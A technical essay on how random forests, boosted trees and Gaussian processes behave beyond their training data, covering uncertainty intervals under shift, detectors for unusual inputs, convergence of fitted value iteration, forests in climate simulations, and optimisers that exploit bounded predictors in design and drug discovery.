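Conformal prediction sets aside some training data for calibration, measures the model's errors there, and widens the model's intervals until they contain about 95% of the calibration targets. This guarantees 95% coverage on average when the new cases and the calibration cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. A random split meets this condition, and with random splits all the conformal methods in the benchmark had at least 94.6% coverage on every dataset.

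A calibration set from the training region contains only errors from that region. If 95% of the y = 2x forest's calibration errors are below 2, its interval is 17 to 21 at both x = 20 and x = 1,000, although the target at x = 20 is 40 if the rule still holds. On Energy, the two ordinary conformal versions of boosted trees raised coverage from 0.02 to only 0.03 and 0.04.

A Gaussian process widens its intervals away from the data until they reach the width set by its prior. The intervals can become too wide to be useful, and the kernel determines how fast they widen. On the Naval dataset, about the wear of a ship's gas turbine, a process with a Gaussian kernel covered every test point, but its intervals were about twice as wide as the whole range of targets. Tuning on the training data replaced that kernel with a rougher one, and coverage fell to 0.80. On Energy, tuning raised coverage from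 0.08 to 0.48. The training data contained no information about which kernel would work beyond them. Across all methods and datasets, improvements found in tuning were almost uncorrelated (0.04) with improvements under hard shift.

### Warnings based on distance

The simplest remedy is to measure an input's distance from the training inputs and withhold the prediction if that distance exceeds a chosen limit. In the y = 2x example, the distance to the nearest training point is 10 at x = 20 and 990 at x = 1,000. A nearest-neighbour model already computes these distances but discards them when it averages the targets. For other models, the check needs a separate copy or summary of the training inputs.

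The result of the distance check depends on how the user scales the features, and a feature that the model ignores can cause the check to flag an input. The check can also miss an input where the prediction exceeds every training target. In the three-point boosting example, the input (1, 1) is at distance 1 from the training point (1, 0), the same distance as between the training points (0, 0) and (1, 0), yet the boosted prediction at (1, 1) is twice the largest target.

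Measuring similarity through the forest avoids the scaling problem but doesn't capture how far an input lies from the training data. *Localized Uncertainty Quantification in Random Forests via Proximities* (2025) builds an interval for each new input from the forest's errors on similar training examples, using only trees that did not train on those examples to measure the errors. In its basic form, the proximity of two inputs is the share of trees in which they fall into the same leaf. Each training example is therefore as close to x = 10 as to x = 1,000, so the interval adapts to noisy regions within the data but does not widen outside the data.

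Weighted conformal prediction gives calibration cases more weight if they resemble the new inputs. The version in the benchmark by Lawal and colleagues derives the weights from a classifier trained to tell training inputs from new ones, so it needs a batch of new inputs in advance. If the calibration data have too little weight near an input, the method returns an infinite interval, which amounts to abstaining. With the same boosted trees that had failed on Energy and Yacht, it abstained on every hard-shift point in both datasets. Over the five extrapolation datasets it abstained on 98% of points. It can also be too cautious, and abstained on 31% of points in the small Yacht dataset without any shift. On the 3% of Concrete points where it gave a finite interval, coverage was only 0.67.

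No check on inputs can detect a concept shift that leaves the distribution of inputs unchanged. In the air-quality data, at most 1.6% of the winter readings lay outside the training range on any single feature, but the relation between the sensor's response and the carbon monoxide level had changed. The Gaussian process's intervals covered only 69–74% of the readings in each month from December to March. Detecting that failure requires new measurements of the target.

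### Unusual combinations of leaves

In *Detecting Evasion Attacks in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, Devos, Perini and colleagues examine an input's leaf pattern, which is the list of leaves it reaches, one per tree. Most possible patterns never occur in training. On a housing dataset with eight features and 20,600 examples, eight boosted trees of depth at most 5 had 385,214 possible patterns. The researchers hypothesise that an attacker who makes small changes to an input to flip a decision usually gives it a leaf pattern unlike any in the training data.

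For a new input with predicted class c, their score is the number of trees in which the input falls in a different leaf from the closest training example, considering only examples of class c that the model classified correctly. A high score triggers an alarm. In the three-point example with four boosted trees, (1, 1) shares two leaves with (1, 0) and the other two with (0, 1), so it differs from its closest training example in two of the four trees. The leaf pattern therefore reveals an input that passes both a range check and a distance check.

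Devos and colleagues tested the leaf score on eight datasets, with 2,000 normal inputs and 2,000 adversarial ones from four attack methods in each test. They report the AUC, the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random normal one, so chance gives 0.5. The AUC was between 0.90 and 1.00 for boosted trees and between 0.91 and 1.00 for random forests. When the attack stopped just past the decision boundary, the model's own uncertainty was a better signal than the leaf score, with an AUC of 0.98 for boosted trees compared with 0.94. Its AUC dropped to 0.63 against attacks that produced wrong predictions with high confidence, while the leaf score reached 0.97.

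Ordinary outlier detectors did much worse, because these adversarial inputs lie close to real ones. For boosted trees, the local outlier factor, which compares an input with its neighbours, scored between 0.53 and 0.73.

The leaf score doesn't detect distance either. The y = 2x forest has the same leaf pattern at x = 1,000 as at x = 10, so the score at x = 1,000 is zero whenever x = 10 is in the reference set. Devos, Meert and Davis (2022) note in *Adversarial Example Detection in Deployed Tree Ensembles*, an earlier version of the work, that comparing patterns this way is equivalent to random-forest proximity. Random-forest proximity therefore also fails to detect distance.

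The tests probably overstate how well the method works, for two reasons. First, none of the four attacks tried to keep the score low, and an attacker who knows about the detector could search for a familiar pattern that still gives the wrong class. Second, half the test inputs were adversarial. If only one input in 1,000 were, and the detector caught 95% of attacks and flagged 5% of normal inputs, about 98% of its alarms would be false.

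### Leaves that hold a Gaussian process

*Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski, 2026) changes the model itself. The tree is oblique, so each test compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. It is also Bayesian, so the weights have a probability distribution, and the model sends each input through the tree many times, drawing new weights each time. Each leaf holds the mean target $\bar y$ and a Gaussian process fitted to the leaf's training examples.

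The model computes the Mahalanobis distance d from the input to the centre of the leaf's training inputs, which takes their spread and correlations into account. The leaf's prediction and variance are then

$$\hat\mu=(1-w)\,\bar y+w\,\mu(x),\qquad \hat\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\epsilon^2+w\,\sigma^2(x),\qquad w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(d-\tau)/T}},$$

where μ(x) and σ²(x) come from the Gaussian process, ε² is a small constant, τ is the distance at which the two parts have equal weight, and T sets how abruptly the weight shifts. With τ = 5 and T = 1, the process has a weight of 5% at d = 2 and more than 99% at d = 10. The total variance also includes the variation between the random passes through the tree.

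On 20 standard datasets, the new tree had a lower error than the same tree with constant leaves on 14, tied on one and lost on five. This comparison is biased towards the new tree, because Andonovikj and colleagues chose its kernel by the error on each test fold. They also trained both trees on a linear function of three features between 0 and 1 and tested them on inputs between 1.3 and 2. The new tree had a much lower error there, and its uncertainty estimate rose with distance from the training data. But a linear target is an easy case for a method that continues trends, and Andonovikj and colleagues do not report how often the intervals contained the true value.

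Inside the data, the formula gives each leaf a variance close to ε² however noisy the leaf's targets are, so intervals there can be too narrow. The distance d is unreliable in small leaves with many features. Its formula requires the inverse of the leaf's covariance matrix, which doesn't exist when the leaf has fewer examples than features. With the common kernels, the prediction far from the data returns to the prior mean and the variance levels off at the prior variance. The prediction μ(x) can also lie outside the range of the training targets, so that range no longer bounds the tree's output. Someone who needs the bound could keep $\bar y$ as the prediction and use d only to widen the interval or raise an alarm.

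## Does a bounded output keep a feedback loop stable?

In a feedback loop, a model's output helps determine its next input or its next training targets, so a small error can grow with every repetition. An alarm helps only if someone can respond to it, and a computer may run the loop thousands of times before anyone looks at the result.

In the simplest loop, each prediction becomes the next input, as when a shop forecasts next month's sales from its own forecast for this month. Suppose the models from the y = 2x example start at x = 3. The line predicts 6, then 12, then 24, and passes three million in the twentieth round. The tree with one training point per leaf predicts 6, then 12, then 20 in every later round.

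A feedback loop with bounded output can still oscillate forever. Suppose a nearest-neighbour model has two training points, input 0 with target 10 and input 10 with target 0, and each prediction becomes the next input. Starting from x = 4, its predictions alternate between 10 and 0. The straight line through the same points, y = 10 − x, alternates only between 6 and 4. The nearest-neighbour model swings further because its output jumps by 10 at x = 5.

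### When predictions become the next training targets

Reinforcement learning is the study of programs that learn to choose sequences of actions so as to collect as much reward as possible. Many of its methods estimate a value function, which gives the total future reward that an agent can expect from each state if it always chooses the best action. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. The true value function v* satisfies

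$$v^*(x)=\max_a\big\{r(x,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E[v^*(x')]\big\},$$

where r(x, a) is the reward for action a in state x, and x′ is the next state.

Value iteration starts with any guess v, computes the right-hand side with v in place of v*, and repeats with the result. Let Tv be the result of one round starting from v. If there are too many states to list, a program can compute Tv at a sample of states $x_1,\dots,x_n$ and fit a regression to those values. The next round's targets are computed from the regression's predictions, so any error in the fit enters the next round's training data.

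Without the regression step, value iteration always converges. The norm ‖u − v‖ is the largest difference between two value functions u and v over all states. For any single action, the right-hand sides for u and v differ only in the discounted term, so they differ by at most γ‖u − v‖. The best actions' totals also differ by at most γ‖u − v‖. Each round therefore shrinks the largest difference to at most γ times its previous size.

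Gordon (1995), in *Stable Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming*, proved that dynamic programming still converges with a regression step for a wide class of models, including k-nearest neighbours. He asked whether the fitting step enlarges or shrinks differences. Models now called averagers never enlarge them. An averager predicts $\sum_i w_i(x)\,y_i$, where the weights are non-negative, sum to at most one, and depend on the sample states but not on the targets. Nearest neighbours, kernel averages and trees with fixed splits all meet this condition.

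Stachurski (2006), in *Continuous State Dynamic Programming via Nonexpansive Approximation*, gives a short proof that he credits to Gordon. Let Lu be the function that the averager produces when its targets are the values of u at the sample states. Then at any state x,

$$|Lu(x)-Lv(x)|=\Big|\sum_i w_i(x)\big(u(x_i)-v(x_i)\big)\Big|\le\sum_i w_i(x)\,|u(x_i)-v(x_i)|\le\max_i|u(x_i)-v(x_i)| .$$

The equality holds because both fits use the same weights. The last step holds because the weights are non-negative and sum to at most one. The largest difference after fitting is therefore no larger than it was before.

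A full round applies T and then L, so

$$\|LTu-LTv\|\le\|Tu-Tv\|\le\gamma\,\|u-v\| .$$

If u and v are the results of two successive rounds, the inequality means that each change is at most γ times the previous one. If γ is below one, the changes shrink at least as fast as a geometric series, so the values converge. There is only one limit, because another round would leave two different limits unchanged, while the inequality requires the distance between them to shrink. With γ = 0.9, any initial difference falls below a tenth of its size within 22 rounds. With γ = 1, the inequality guarantees only that differences do not grow.

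Gordon also showed that when an averager's weights sum to one, the fitted method gives the same values as exact value iteration in a different environment. In that environment, an agent that arrives at $x$ immediately jumps to the sample state $x_i$ with probability $w_i(x)$, the averager's weight on $x_i$. With one nearest neighbour, the agent always jumps to the closest sample state, which, as Stachurski points out, amounts to replacing the continuous state space with a grid.

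### Why linear regression can diverge

*Approximate Dynamic Programming*, a chapter of a draft textbook on control and reinforcement learning, presents a two-state example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with no choice of action. The states have feature values x = 1 and x = 2. Both lead to the second state, and every reward is zero, so the true value of both is zero. The model is a line through the origin, V(x) = θx, which is correct for both states when θ = 0.

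In each round, both states get the target γ · 2θ, because the next state is always the second one. The least-squares weight for these two targets is

$$\theta'=\frac{1\cdot 2\gamma\theta+2\cdot 2\gamma\theta}{1^2+2^2}=\frac{6}{5}\,\gamma\,\theta .$$

Each fit multiplies the weight θ by 6γ/5, where γ is the discount. If γ is above 5/6, the weight grows without limit unless it starts at zero. With γ = 0.9 and θ = 1, both targets are 1.8 and the new weight is 1.08. The chapter gives 1.2, which is the result without the discount. The table shows the estimated value of the second state. The nearest-neighbour model starts from the same estimate and uses both states as training points.

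| Round | Line through the origin | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 1.8 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 0.70 |
| 50 | 94 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 4,400 | 0.00005 |

The line's prediction for the second state is 2/5 of the first target plus 4/5 of the second. These weights are non-negative but sum to 6/5, so the fit can enlarge a difference by 20%, which outweighs the 10% reduction from the discount. Adding an intercept would fix the problem here, because a horizontal line would fit the two equal targets exactly.

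An intercept does not make linear regression an averager, however. A fit with fixed weights can enlarge a difference by at most a factor equal to the sum of the weights' absolute values. In the y = 2x example, which has an intercept, that sum is about 4.2 at x = 20 and 1.5 at x = 10, the last training point. Even inside the training range, changing each target by up to 1 can therefore move the line's prediction by 1.5.

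A sum above one allows divergence but does not guarantee it. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in the first state spends one step there, and its later steps in the second state have a total discounted weight of 9. If the fit weights the two states by 1 and 9, the new θ is 0.92 and the process converges to zero. *Approximate Dynamic Programming* states that this kind of weighting guarantees convergence for linear models when the rule for choosing actions is fixed, but the result does not extend to more general models.

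Choosing the best action adds another source of error. The same chapter reports an experiment by Boyan and Moore in which an agent had to reach one corner of a square at the lowest cost. The true cost function was linear, so a quadratic regression could represent it exactly. But early on, the regression underestimated the costs at the opposite corner. In the next round, moves away from the goal therefore appeared low-cost, which lowered the estimates further, and the process diverged. A two-layer neural network diverged similarly on a task where a car had to climb a hill.

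### What convergence does not guarantee

An averager can converge to the wrong values. Suppose an agent can never leave either of two states, one of which yields a reward of 1 at every step and the other nothing. With γ = 0.9, their true values are 10 and 0. A model that puts both states in one leaf must give them the same value c, which converges to 5, the solution of c = 0.5 + 0.9c.

The size of the error depends on how well the averager could represent the true values if it had them as targets. Let ε be its largest error in that case, ‖Lv* − v*‖, and let $\hat v$ be the limit of the fitted process. Because $\hat v=LT\hat v$ and v* = Tv*,

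$$\|\hat v-v^*\|\le\|LT\hat v-LTv^*\|+\|Lv^*-v^*\|\le\gamma\,\|\hat v-v^*\|+\varepsilon ,$$

and so the error is at most ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, a representation error of 1 can become an error of 100.

More data can reduce this error. In *Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning in Average-Cost Problems*, Ormoneit and Glynn (2002) studied methods based on local averages, which can use nearest neighbours, grids or trees. They proved that, for long-run average cost without discounting, these methods converge to a unique approximation and find an optimal strategy as the amount of data grows without limit.

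An averager may need many sample states to cover a large state space. In *Limiting extrapolation in linear approximate value iteration*, Lazaric, Zanette and colleagues seek a compromise between averaging and linear regression. Their method estimates values at a set of anchor states and combines them. Errors grow linearly with the number of rounds, instead of exponentially, if every state's features are a weighted average of the anchors' features. In simple simulations, the method worked on problems where ordinary least squares diverged.

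Most practical tree methods do not meet Gordon's condition, because they grow a new tree in each round and choose its splits from the new targets. A small change in the targets can therefore change the weights. For example, suppose a tree with a single split is trained on the inputs 0, 1 and 2, with targets 0, 4.9 and 10. The best split groups the first two points, and the tree predicts 2.45 at x = 1. If the second target rises by 0.2, to 5.1, the best split groups the last two points instead, and the prediction at x = 1 rises by 5.1, to 7.55.

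Ernst, Geurts and Wehenkel (2005), in *Tree-Based Batch Mode Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish trees that keep their structure in every round, which are averagers and converge, from trees regrown each round, which are not guaranteed to converge. The values of regrown trees may keep changing forever, but they cannot go to infinity. If no reward exceeds R in absolute value and the first guess is zero, the targets in any round are at most R plus γ times the previous round's largest value. Averaging cannot raise that limit, so no value ever exceeds R/(1 − γ), which is 10 for R = 1 and γ = 0.9.

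Estimates can oscillate forever even when the leaves are fixed, if the agent acts on those estimates while it learns. Gordon gives an example in *Stable Fitted Reinforcement Learning* using the sarsa algorithm, which updates its cost estimates after each trip through the environment. The agent's only choice is between an upper and a lower path at the start. The last step costs 1 on the upper path and 2 on the lower one, but the model must use a single estimate for both.

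When the upper path looks better, the agent takes it more often, so its lower-cost last step dominates the data and the shared estimate falls. When the lower path looks better, the estimate rises. The first steps of both paths lead to states with the same estimated cost, so chance determines which path looks better, and the preference switches infinitely often. Lowering the learning rate towards zero would not have stopped the switching. Gordon proved that such oscillations at worst continue within a region around the true values, whose size depends partly on how accurately the model can represent those values. An agent that explores according to a fixed rule does converge.

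### When predictions change the state of a simulation

Gordon's proof compares the predictions that two sets of targets produce for the same input. In a simulation, the targets are fixed after training, but each prediction changes the next input and therefore the weights. The proof does not apply in that case, and only the range of the training targets limits the output.

Many simulations also use the output as a rate of change. If x is the state of the system, such as the temperatures in an atmosphere, one time step of length Δt is

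$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\Delta t\,\big[g(x_t)+f(x_t)\big],$$

where g contains the known physics and f is the learned model. If every training target lies between −M and M, a forest can change the state by at most MΔt in one step. But changes add up. A forest that heats the air by 0.1 K a day too much will make it 36 K too warm after a year if nothing counteracts the error.

The outcome therefore also depends on the known physics. If g removes 5% of any excess warmth each day, the forest's error of 0.1 K a day leads to a steady excess of 2 K. If the learned model extrapolates linearly and adds 0.1 K a day for each degree of excess, it heats the air faster than g cools it, and the excess doubles about every 14 days. A bounded rate can prevent this exponential growth but can still cause a slow drift or leave the simulation in a wrong steady state.

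### A random forest in a climate model

Climate models divide the atmosphere into grid cells, often about 100 km wide, and compute the flow of air between them from the laws of physics. Thunderstorms and other convection, in which warm moist air rises, are too small for this grid, so a separate component called a convection scheme estimates how they heat, cool, moisten or dry each column of air.

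O'Gorman and Dwyer trained a random forest to imitate an existing convection scheme, then used it in place of that scheme. The inputs were the temperature and humidity at 21 heights, plus surface pressure. The 42 outputs were the rates at which convection changes temperature and humidity at those heights. The forest had ten trees with at least ten examples in every leaf, and its 700,000 training examples corresponded to just under five years of simulated weather.

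As expected from the convex-hull argument, the forest kept energy in balance and rainfall non-negative. The typical energy imbalance was 0.2 watts per square metre in both the test and training data. Neural networks in two other studies had imbalances of 50 to 100 watts per square metre, although O'Gorman and Dwyer note that the networks did not cause all of the imbalance and that a correction could remove it.

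The climate model called the forest every ten minutes of simulated time and ran for 1,600 days without numerical instability. Over the last 900 days, its mean rainfall, extreme rainfall and tropical temperatures closely matched those produced with the original scheme. O'Gorman and Dwyer also tried small neural networks and found them less robust. They suggested that averaging might help stability, because it keeps the forest's heating and drying rates close to those in the training data even when the air conditions are not. The test was easy in some respects, since the simulated planet was covered with water and had no seasons, and the forest only had to reproduce a known, deterministic scheme.

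O'Gorman and Dwyer also simulated two climates, a control climate with a mean surface air temperature of 288 K and a warm climate at 295 K. A forest trained on both reproduced the changes in rainfall between them. With a forest trained only on the control climate, the simulation of the warm climate still ran, but the changes in rainfall in the tropics and subtropics were wrong and much too large. When they tested this forest on stored data from the warm climate, it had no skill in predicting convective heating within about 25 degrees of the equator.

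The warm tropics were hotter than any place in the control climate, and convection there reached higher. The control data contained no similar examples, so the forest could only average heating rates from cooler columns of air with shallower convection. O'Gorman and Dwyer estimated where this problem should begin by finding the latitude at which the warm climate is as hot as the control climate's equator. That latitude was 19 degrees near the surface and 24 degrees at mid-height, close to the observed limit. In the running model, winds then spread the errors to other latitudes.

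Training only on the warm climate worked well for both climates. The warm planet has cooler regions at higher latitudes, where the air resembles that at lower latitudes of the control planet. O'Gorman and Dwyer checked this explanation by training a forest only on warm-climate data from more than 25 degrees from the equator. It failed in the warm tropics but made good predictions for the control tropics. Accuracy depended on whether the training data contained similar columns of air, whatever their latitude.

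Yuval and O'Gorman (2020), in *Stable machine-learning parameterization of subgrid processes for climate modeling*, tried a harder task, training their forest on a detailed simulation rather than an existing scheme. The simulation used a 12 km grid and again modelled a planet covered with water. They then used the forest to correct the same model run on a 96 km grid. Without the forest, the coarse model produced one strong band of tropical rain where the detailed simulation had two. With the forest, it produced both bands, ran stably for 1,000 days and needed about a thirtieth of the detailed simulation's computing time.

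The forest's bounded outputs did not prevent two problems. When it predicted radiative heating at all heights, temperatures in the stratosphere drifted, so Yuval and O'Gorman used the model's ordinary radiation calculation above 11.8 km. They also built a version that did not track falling rain and snow from one time step to the next. This version developed a harmful feedback until they set some of its outputs above that height to zero.

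### Forests and neural networks on the same data

Early attempts with neural networks often failed. In *Coupled online learning as a way to tackle instabilities and biases*, Rasp (2019) describes an earlier project in which he and his colleagues achieved one stable simulation, but small changes to the training data or to the choice of inputs and outputs made others blow up. In those runs, the network's heating and drying rates became increasingly unrealistic in individual columns of air. Rasp attributes such failures partly to the model creating its own climate as the simulation runs, which probably lies somewhat outside the training data.

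These failures could not show whether forests were more stable, because the studies of forests had used different data. Brenowitz, Henn and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Climate Model Dynamics*, trained a forest and a ReLU network on the same examples. The examples came from a global simulation with realistic land and mountains, run on a 3 km grid and averaged to 200 km. At every height, the network explained more of the variation in heating in stored test data than the forest did, but its global average was more biased.

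Brenowitz and colleagues then ran each model inside a ten-day weather simulation. The simulation with the network crashed after about seven days. Until then, it had given the best forecasts of the height of the 500-millibar pressure surface, a standard measure of large-scale weather. The simulation with the forest finished. It forecast humidity well for a few days, but its atmosphere then gradually dried out. A baseline with conventional formulas drifted less than either, though both learned models had smaller errors for up to five days.

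The simulated period, which began on 5 August 2016, fell within the dates of the training data. The network still crashed, so good accuracy on stored data from that period was not enough to keep the simulation stable.

Brenowitz and colleagues suggest that the forest was likely more robust because its outputs stay in the convex hull of the training targets. They did not test this explanation separately, for example by limiting the network's outputs to the training range. They report runs from only one starting date, and the forest differed from the network in other ways, such as its stepwise response to small changes in the air. An earlier study by some of the same researchers linked the crashes to interactions between atmospheric waves and a network's response to small disturbances. These interactions can start to amplify disturbances while every output is still within the training range.

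In *Use of neural networks for stable, accurate and physically consistent parameterization*, Yuval, O'Gorman and Hill (2020) provide the strongest evidence that stability does not require a forest. They trained ReLU networks on the same detailed simulation that Yuval and O'Gorman had used. Simulations using these networks ran for 600 days without crashing or drifting. This held for several network depths and two grid sizes, and even a much less accurate network was stable.

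The forest and the best network reproduced the climate about equally well. The network was more accurate on stored data and needed about 1,900 times less memory, while the forest did better on extreme rainfall. The network produced slightly negative rainfall in 20% of three-hour periods, which the forest's averaging rules out. The network also needed an explicit limit to keep the amount of water in the air from going negative. Without that limit, the simulated climate was substantially different, but the simulation did not crash.

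Yuval and colleagues think careful preparation of the training data may explain their success. Earlier studies had estimated rates of change from differences over three hours and combined several physical processes into one target. Yuval and colleagues instead calculated the rate at each moment, separately for each process. The choice of inputs also mattered, because the simulation became unstable when they gave the network temperatures and humidities from the stratosphere.

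These direct comparisons date from 2020. Climate researchers have since worked mainly with neural networks, and some train them inside a running simulation, much as Rasp proposed. The early crashes are therefore weak evidence about the networks of 2025 and 2026.

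## Can an optimiser still exploit a bounded predictor?

A random forest in a climate model makes predictions for whatever atmospheric conditions the simulation produces. An optimiser instead searches for the inputs with the highest predictions. The predictor then serves as a proxy, a learned score that people optimise in place of the quantity they care about. Because the highest predictions tend to be too high, the optimiser tends to select inputs that the proxy scores wrongly.

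### Why a search finds overestimates

Suppose engineers score 1,000 candidate designs, each with a true value of 0, using a proxy whose errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores are right on average, but the highest will be about 3.2. With a million candidates, it will be about 4.9. A longer search therefore raises the top score, while the true value of the chosen design stays at 0.

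A search can also leave the training data. Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, describe how engineers usually look for a good design when they cannot run new experiments. They fit a model $\hat f$ to the records of past designs and their measured values. Starting from a recorded design, they then repeat the step

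$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\eta\,\nabla\hat f(x_k),$$

where the gradient $\nabla\hat f$ points in the direction in which the prediction rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. In many problems, valid designs fill only a thin part of the input space. Most strings of amino acids, for instance, do not form a working protein. If the model overestimates designs outside that part, the steps lead there.

A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so the search never reaches a peak. In the y = 2x example, suppose the true value follows the line up to x = 10 and then falls by 1 for each further unit of x. If the search may use any x up to 1,000, it will choose 1,000, where the predicted value is 2,000 and the true value is −970.

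Trabucco and colleagues train a neural network to give lower predictions where the search would go. During training, they run 50 steps of the search from recorded designs and collect the endpoints, whose distribution they call μ. The network minimises

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E_{D}\big[(\hat f(x)-y)^2\big]+\alpha\Big(\mathbb E_{\mu}\big[\hat f(x)\big]-\mathbb E_{D}\big[\hat f(x)\big]\Big),$$

where D is the set of records. The squared error keeps the network close to the measured values, while the rest of the formula lowers predictions at the endpoints and raises them at recorded designs. If α is too small, overestimates remain, and if it is too large, the search cannot move away from the records. The final search also takes 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered the predictions. Trabucco and colleagues report the best results on four of seven design tasks.

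The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) calls the exploitation of such errors "objective hacking". It notes that offline methods often avoid regions where the model is uncertain. This requires an uncertainty measure that grows outside the data, but the spread between a forest's trees stays constant there.

The gradient search does not work on a forest. Predictions are constant within each box, so the gradient is zero and the search stays where it started. But other methods need no gradient. A genetic algorithm, for example, mutates and recombines candidates and keeps those with the highest scores.

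### What the bound limits

If a proxy $\hat f$ never exceeds M, then at any input x its overestimate of the true value f(x) satisfies

$$\hat f(x)-f(x)\;\le\;M-f(x).$$

For a non-extrapolating predictor, M is the largest training target. The right-hand side still contains the true value, which the predictor does not limit. Suppose predicted values cannot exceed 1, but true values can be as low as −100. The current design's true and predicted values are both 0.5. The table shows what can happen when an optimiser replaces this design.

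| Proxy | Predicted value of new design | True value | Predicted change | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum of 1 | 1 | −100 | +0.5 | −100.5 |
| No maximum | 1,000,000 | −100 | +999,999.5 | −100.5 |

The bound reduces the overestimate from 1,000,100 to 101 but does not change the real loss. Only a limit on the true values, or on the designs the optimiser may choose, can reduce that loss.

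A limit on the predicted gain is still useful when someone weighs that gain against a cost or other predictions. A manufacturer who knows that the gain cannot exceed 0.5 will not spend 2 on the new design. If the final score is a weighted sum of several predictions, a bounded prediction cannot outweigh a large enough penalty from the others.

A forest also cannot predict a value below the lowest in its training data, which is a problem when a design is worse than any on record. If every recorded design has a value between 0 and 1, the forest predicts at least 0 for a design whose true value is −100.

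Good average accuracy does not ensure a good optimum, even when the true values are bounded too. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews a theorem by Balkanski and Singer about a class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1. Someone who knows such a function can minimise it efficiently, and a learner can predict its values with a small average error from a moderate number of random samples. But no algorithm that sees only the samples can guarantee a point whose value is much closer than 1/2 to the minimum, unless the number of samples grows faster than any polynomial in the number of dimensions.

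The gap can therefore be about half the range. These functions divide their input dimensions into groups, and the location of the minimum depends on a part of the grouping that the samples do not reveal. That part hardly affects the function's value at most inputs, so the average error can be small. The theorem covers every learning algorithm, including forests and neural networks.

Qian and colleagues respond that the model needs to be accurate only along the path the optimiser takes. For convex functions, they prove that accurate gradients along this path are enough for a standard descent method. But the path depends on the model, so engineers cannot collect data along it in advance.

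### The highest score belongs to a whole region

A tree gives the same score to every input in a leaf, so infinitely many inputs usually tie for the highest score. In the y = 2x example, the tree predicts 20 for every x above 9.5. If the search can go up to x = 1,000, only 0.05% of these tied inputs lie within the range of the training data. If the true value falls after x = 10 as before, a search that picks a tied input at random gets a true value of about −475 on average. The line's choice of x = 1,000 gives a worse value, −970, but neither result is useful.

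A simple remedy is to break ties by choosing the input closest to a training example, which does not lower the predicted value. Here the search would choose x = 10, which has a true value of 20. In a single tree, this rule always finds an ordinary input, because every leaf contains at least one training example.

A forest can score an unusual input strictly higher than ordinary ones. The three-point example from the discussion of boosting had a target of 0 at (0, 0) and 10 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A forest for this data could have two trees with one split each, one on the first feature and the other on the second. Each tree predicts 10 if its feature is 1, and 5, the mean of 0 and 10, if its feature is 0.

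| Input | Tree on feature 1 | Tree on feature 2 | Forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| (1, 0) | 10 | 5 | 7.5 |
| (0, 1) | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| (1, 1) | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The forest scores (1, 1), a combination that never occurred in training, higher than any training example. If the features are two medicines that each help but are dangerous together, the true value at (1, 1) might be −100. The forest would then overestimate it by 110, and the boosted model, which predicts 20, by 120. An optimiser would choose this dangerous combination with either model.

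### Molecules designed against a random forest

Drug researchers pair a generator, a program that proposes new molecules, with a model that predicts whether a molecule will act on a target protein. In *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019), Renz and colleagues tested whether generators exploit such models. Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto repeated the experiment in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules* (2022) and disputed Renz and colleagues' interpretation.

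Renz and colleagues used three datasets, each about a different protein. They split each dataset at random into halves with the same share of active molecules, trained a forest on one half, and used three kinds of generator to maximise its score. The score was the share of trees that classified a molecule as active, so it could not exceed 1. They also trained two control forests, whose scores the generators did not use. One was trained on the same half with a different random seed, and the other on the remaining half.

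As the score of the optimised forest rose, the control scores levelled off much lower, and in some runs they fell. Renz and colleagues reasoned that a truly active molecule should score well with all three forests, so they concluded that the generators had exploited features peculiar to one forest or its training data. They suggested stopping the search once the control scores stop rising.

Langevin and colleagues measured how much the forests disagreed before any optimisation. They set aside a tenth of each dataset, enlarged this sample with chemically similar molecules, and scored it with all the forests. For the molecules that the forest used for optimisation scored highest, its scores differed by an average of about 0.3 from those of the forest trained on the other half of the data. For EGFR, one of the three proteins, the best of these molecules scored between 0.5 and 0.6 with one forest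 and below 0.2 with the other. A generator that simply produced more molecules of this kind would show the same gap.

They then estimated the control scores to expect at each level of the optimised score. The control scores during generation never fell below the expected range, so Langevin and colleagues blamed the predictive models and their small, noisy datasets. The EGFR dataset, for instance, had 842 molecules, only 40 of them active.

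To check this explanation, they built two tasks on which the forests agreed from the start. For the protein JAK2, they doubled the number of trees to 200 and required at least three molecules in each leaf instead of one. For another protein, ALDH1, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the two halves of the data. When they ran the generators again, the optimised and control scores stayed close together.

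These results support the advice to use less noisy models, but they do not rule out the generators as a cause of the overestimates. Picking the highest-scoring molecules from a held-out sample is a small search, and it selects overestimates just as a generator does. Suppose two forests' scores both average 0.1, have the same spread and have a correlation of only 0.2. In a simple linear model, a molecule that scores 0.55 with one forest then scores 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.19 on average with the other. The random errors come from the models, as Langevin and colleagues argue, and selection turns them into a consistent overestimate, as Renz and colleagues observed.

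The comparison with expected scores was also lenient. The expected range was based on the spread of individual molecules' scores, while the generators' curves were averages over many molecules, and an average can fall far before it leaves such a range. On EGFR, no held-out molecule scored above 0.6, so there was no comparison for generated molecules that scored higher.

Langevin and colleagues changed the starting molecules as well as the models. Renz and colleagues had started the generators from random molecules in a large public database, but Langevin and colleagues started them from the held-out molecules, which resemble the training data. Either change could have closed the gap. Agreement between forests is also weaker evidence than accuracy, because two forests trained on nearly matching halves of the data share many of their errors, and a generator that exploits a shared error raises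 both scores.

Langevin and colleagues acknowledge that generators may still exploit errors. Even on the tasks where the scores agreed, one generator produced molecules that no drug chemist would want, with repeated rings and long chains linked by sulphur–sulphur bonds. The forests predicted only activity, so their scores did not penalise molecules that were unstable or impossible to make.

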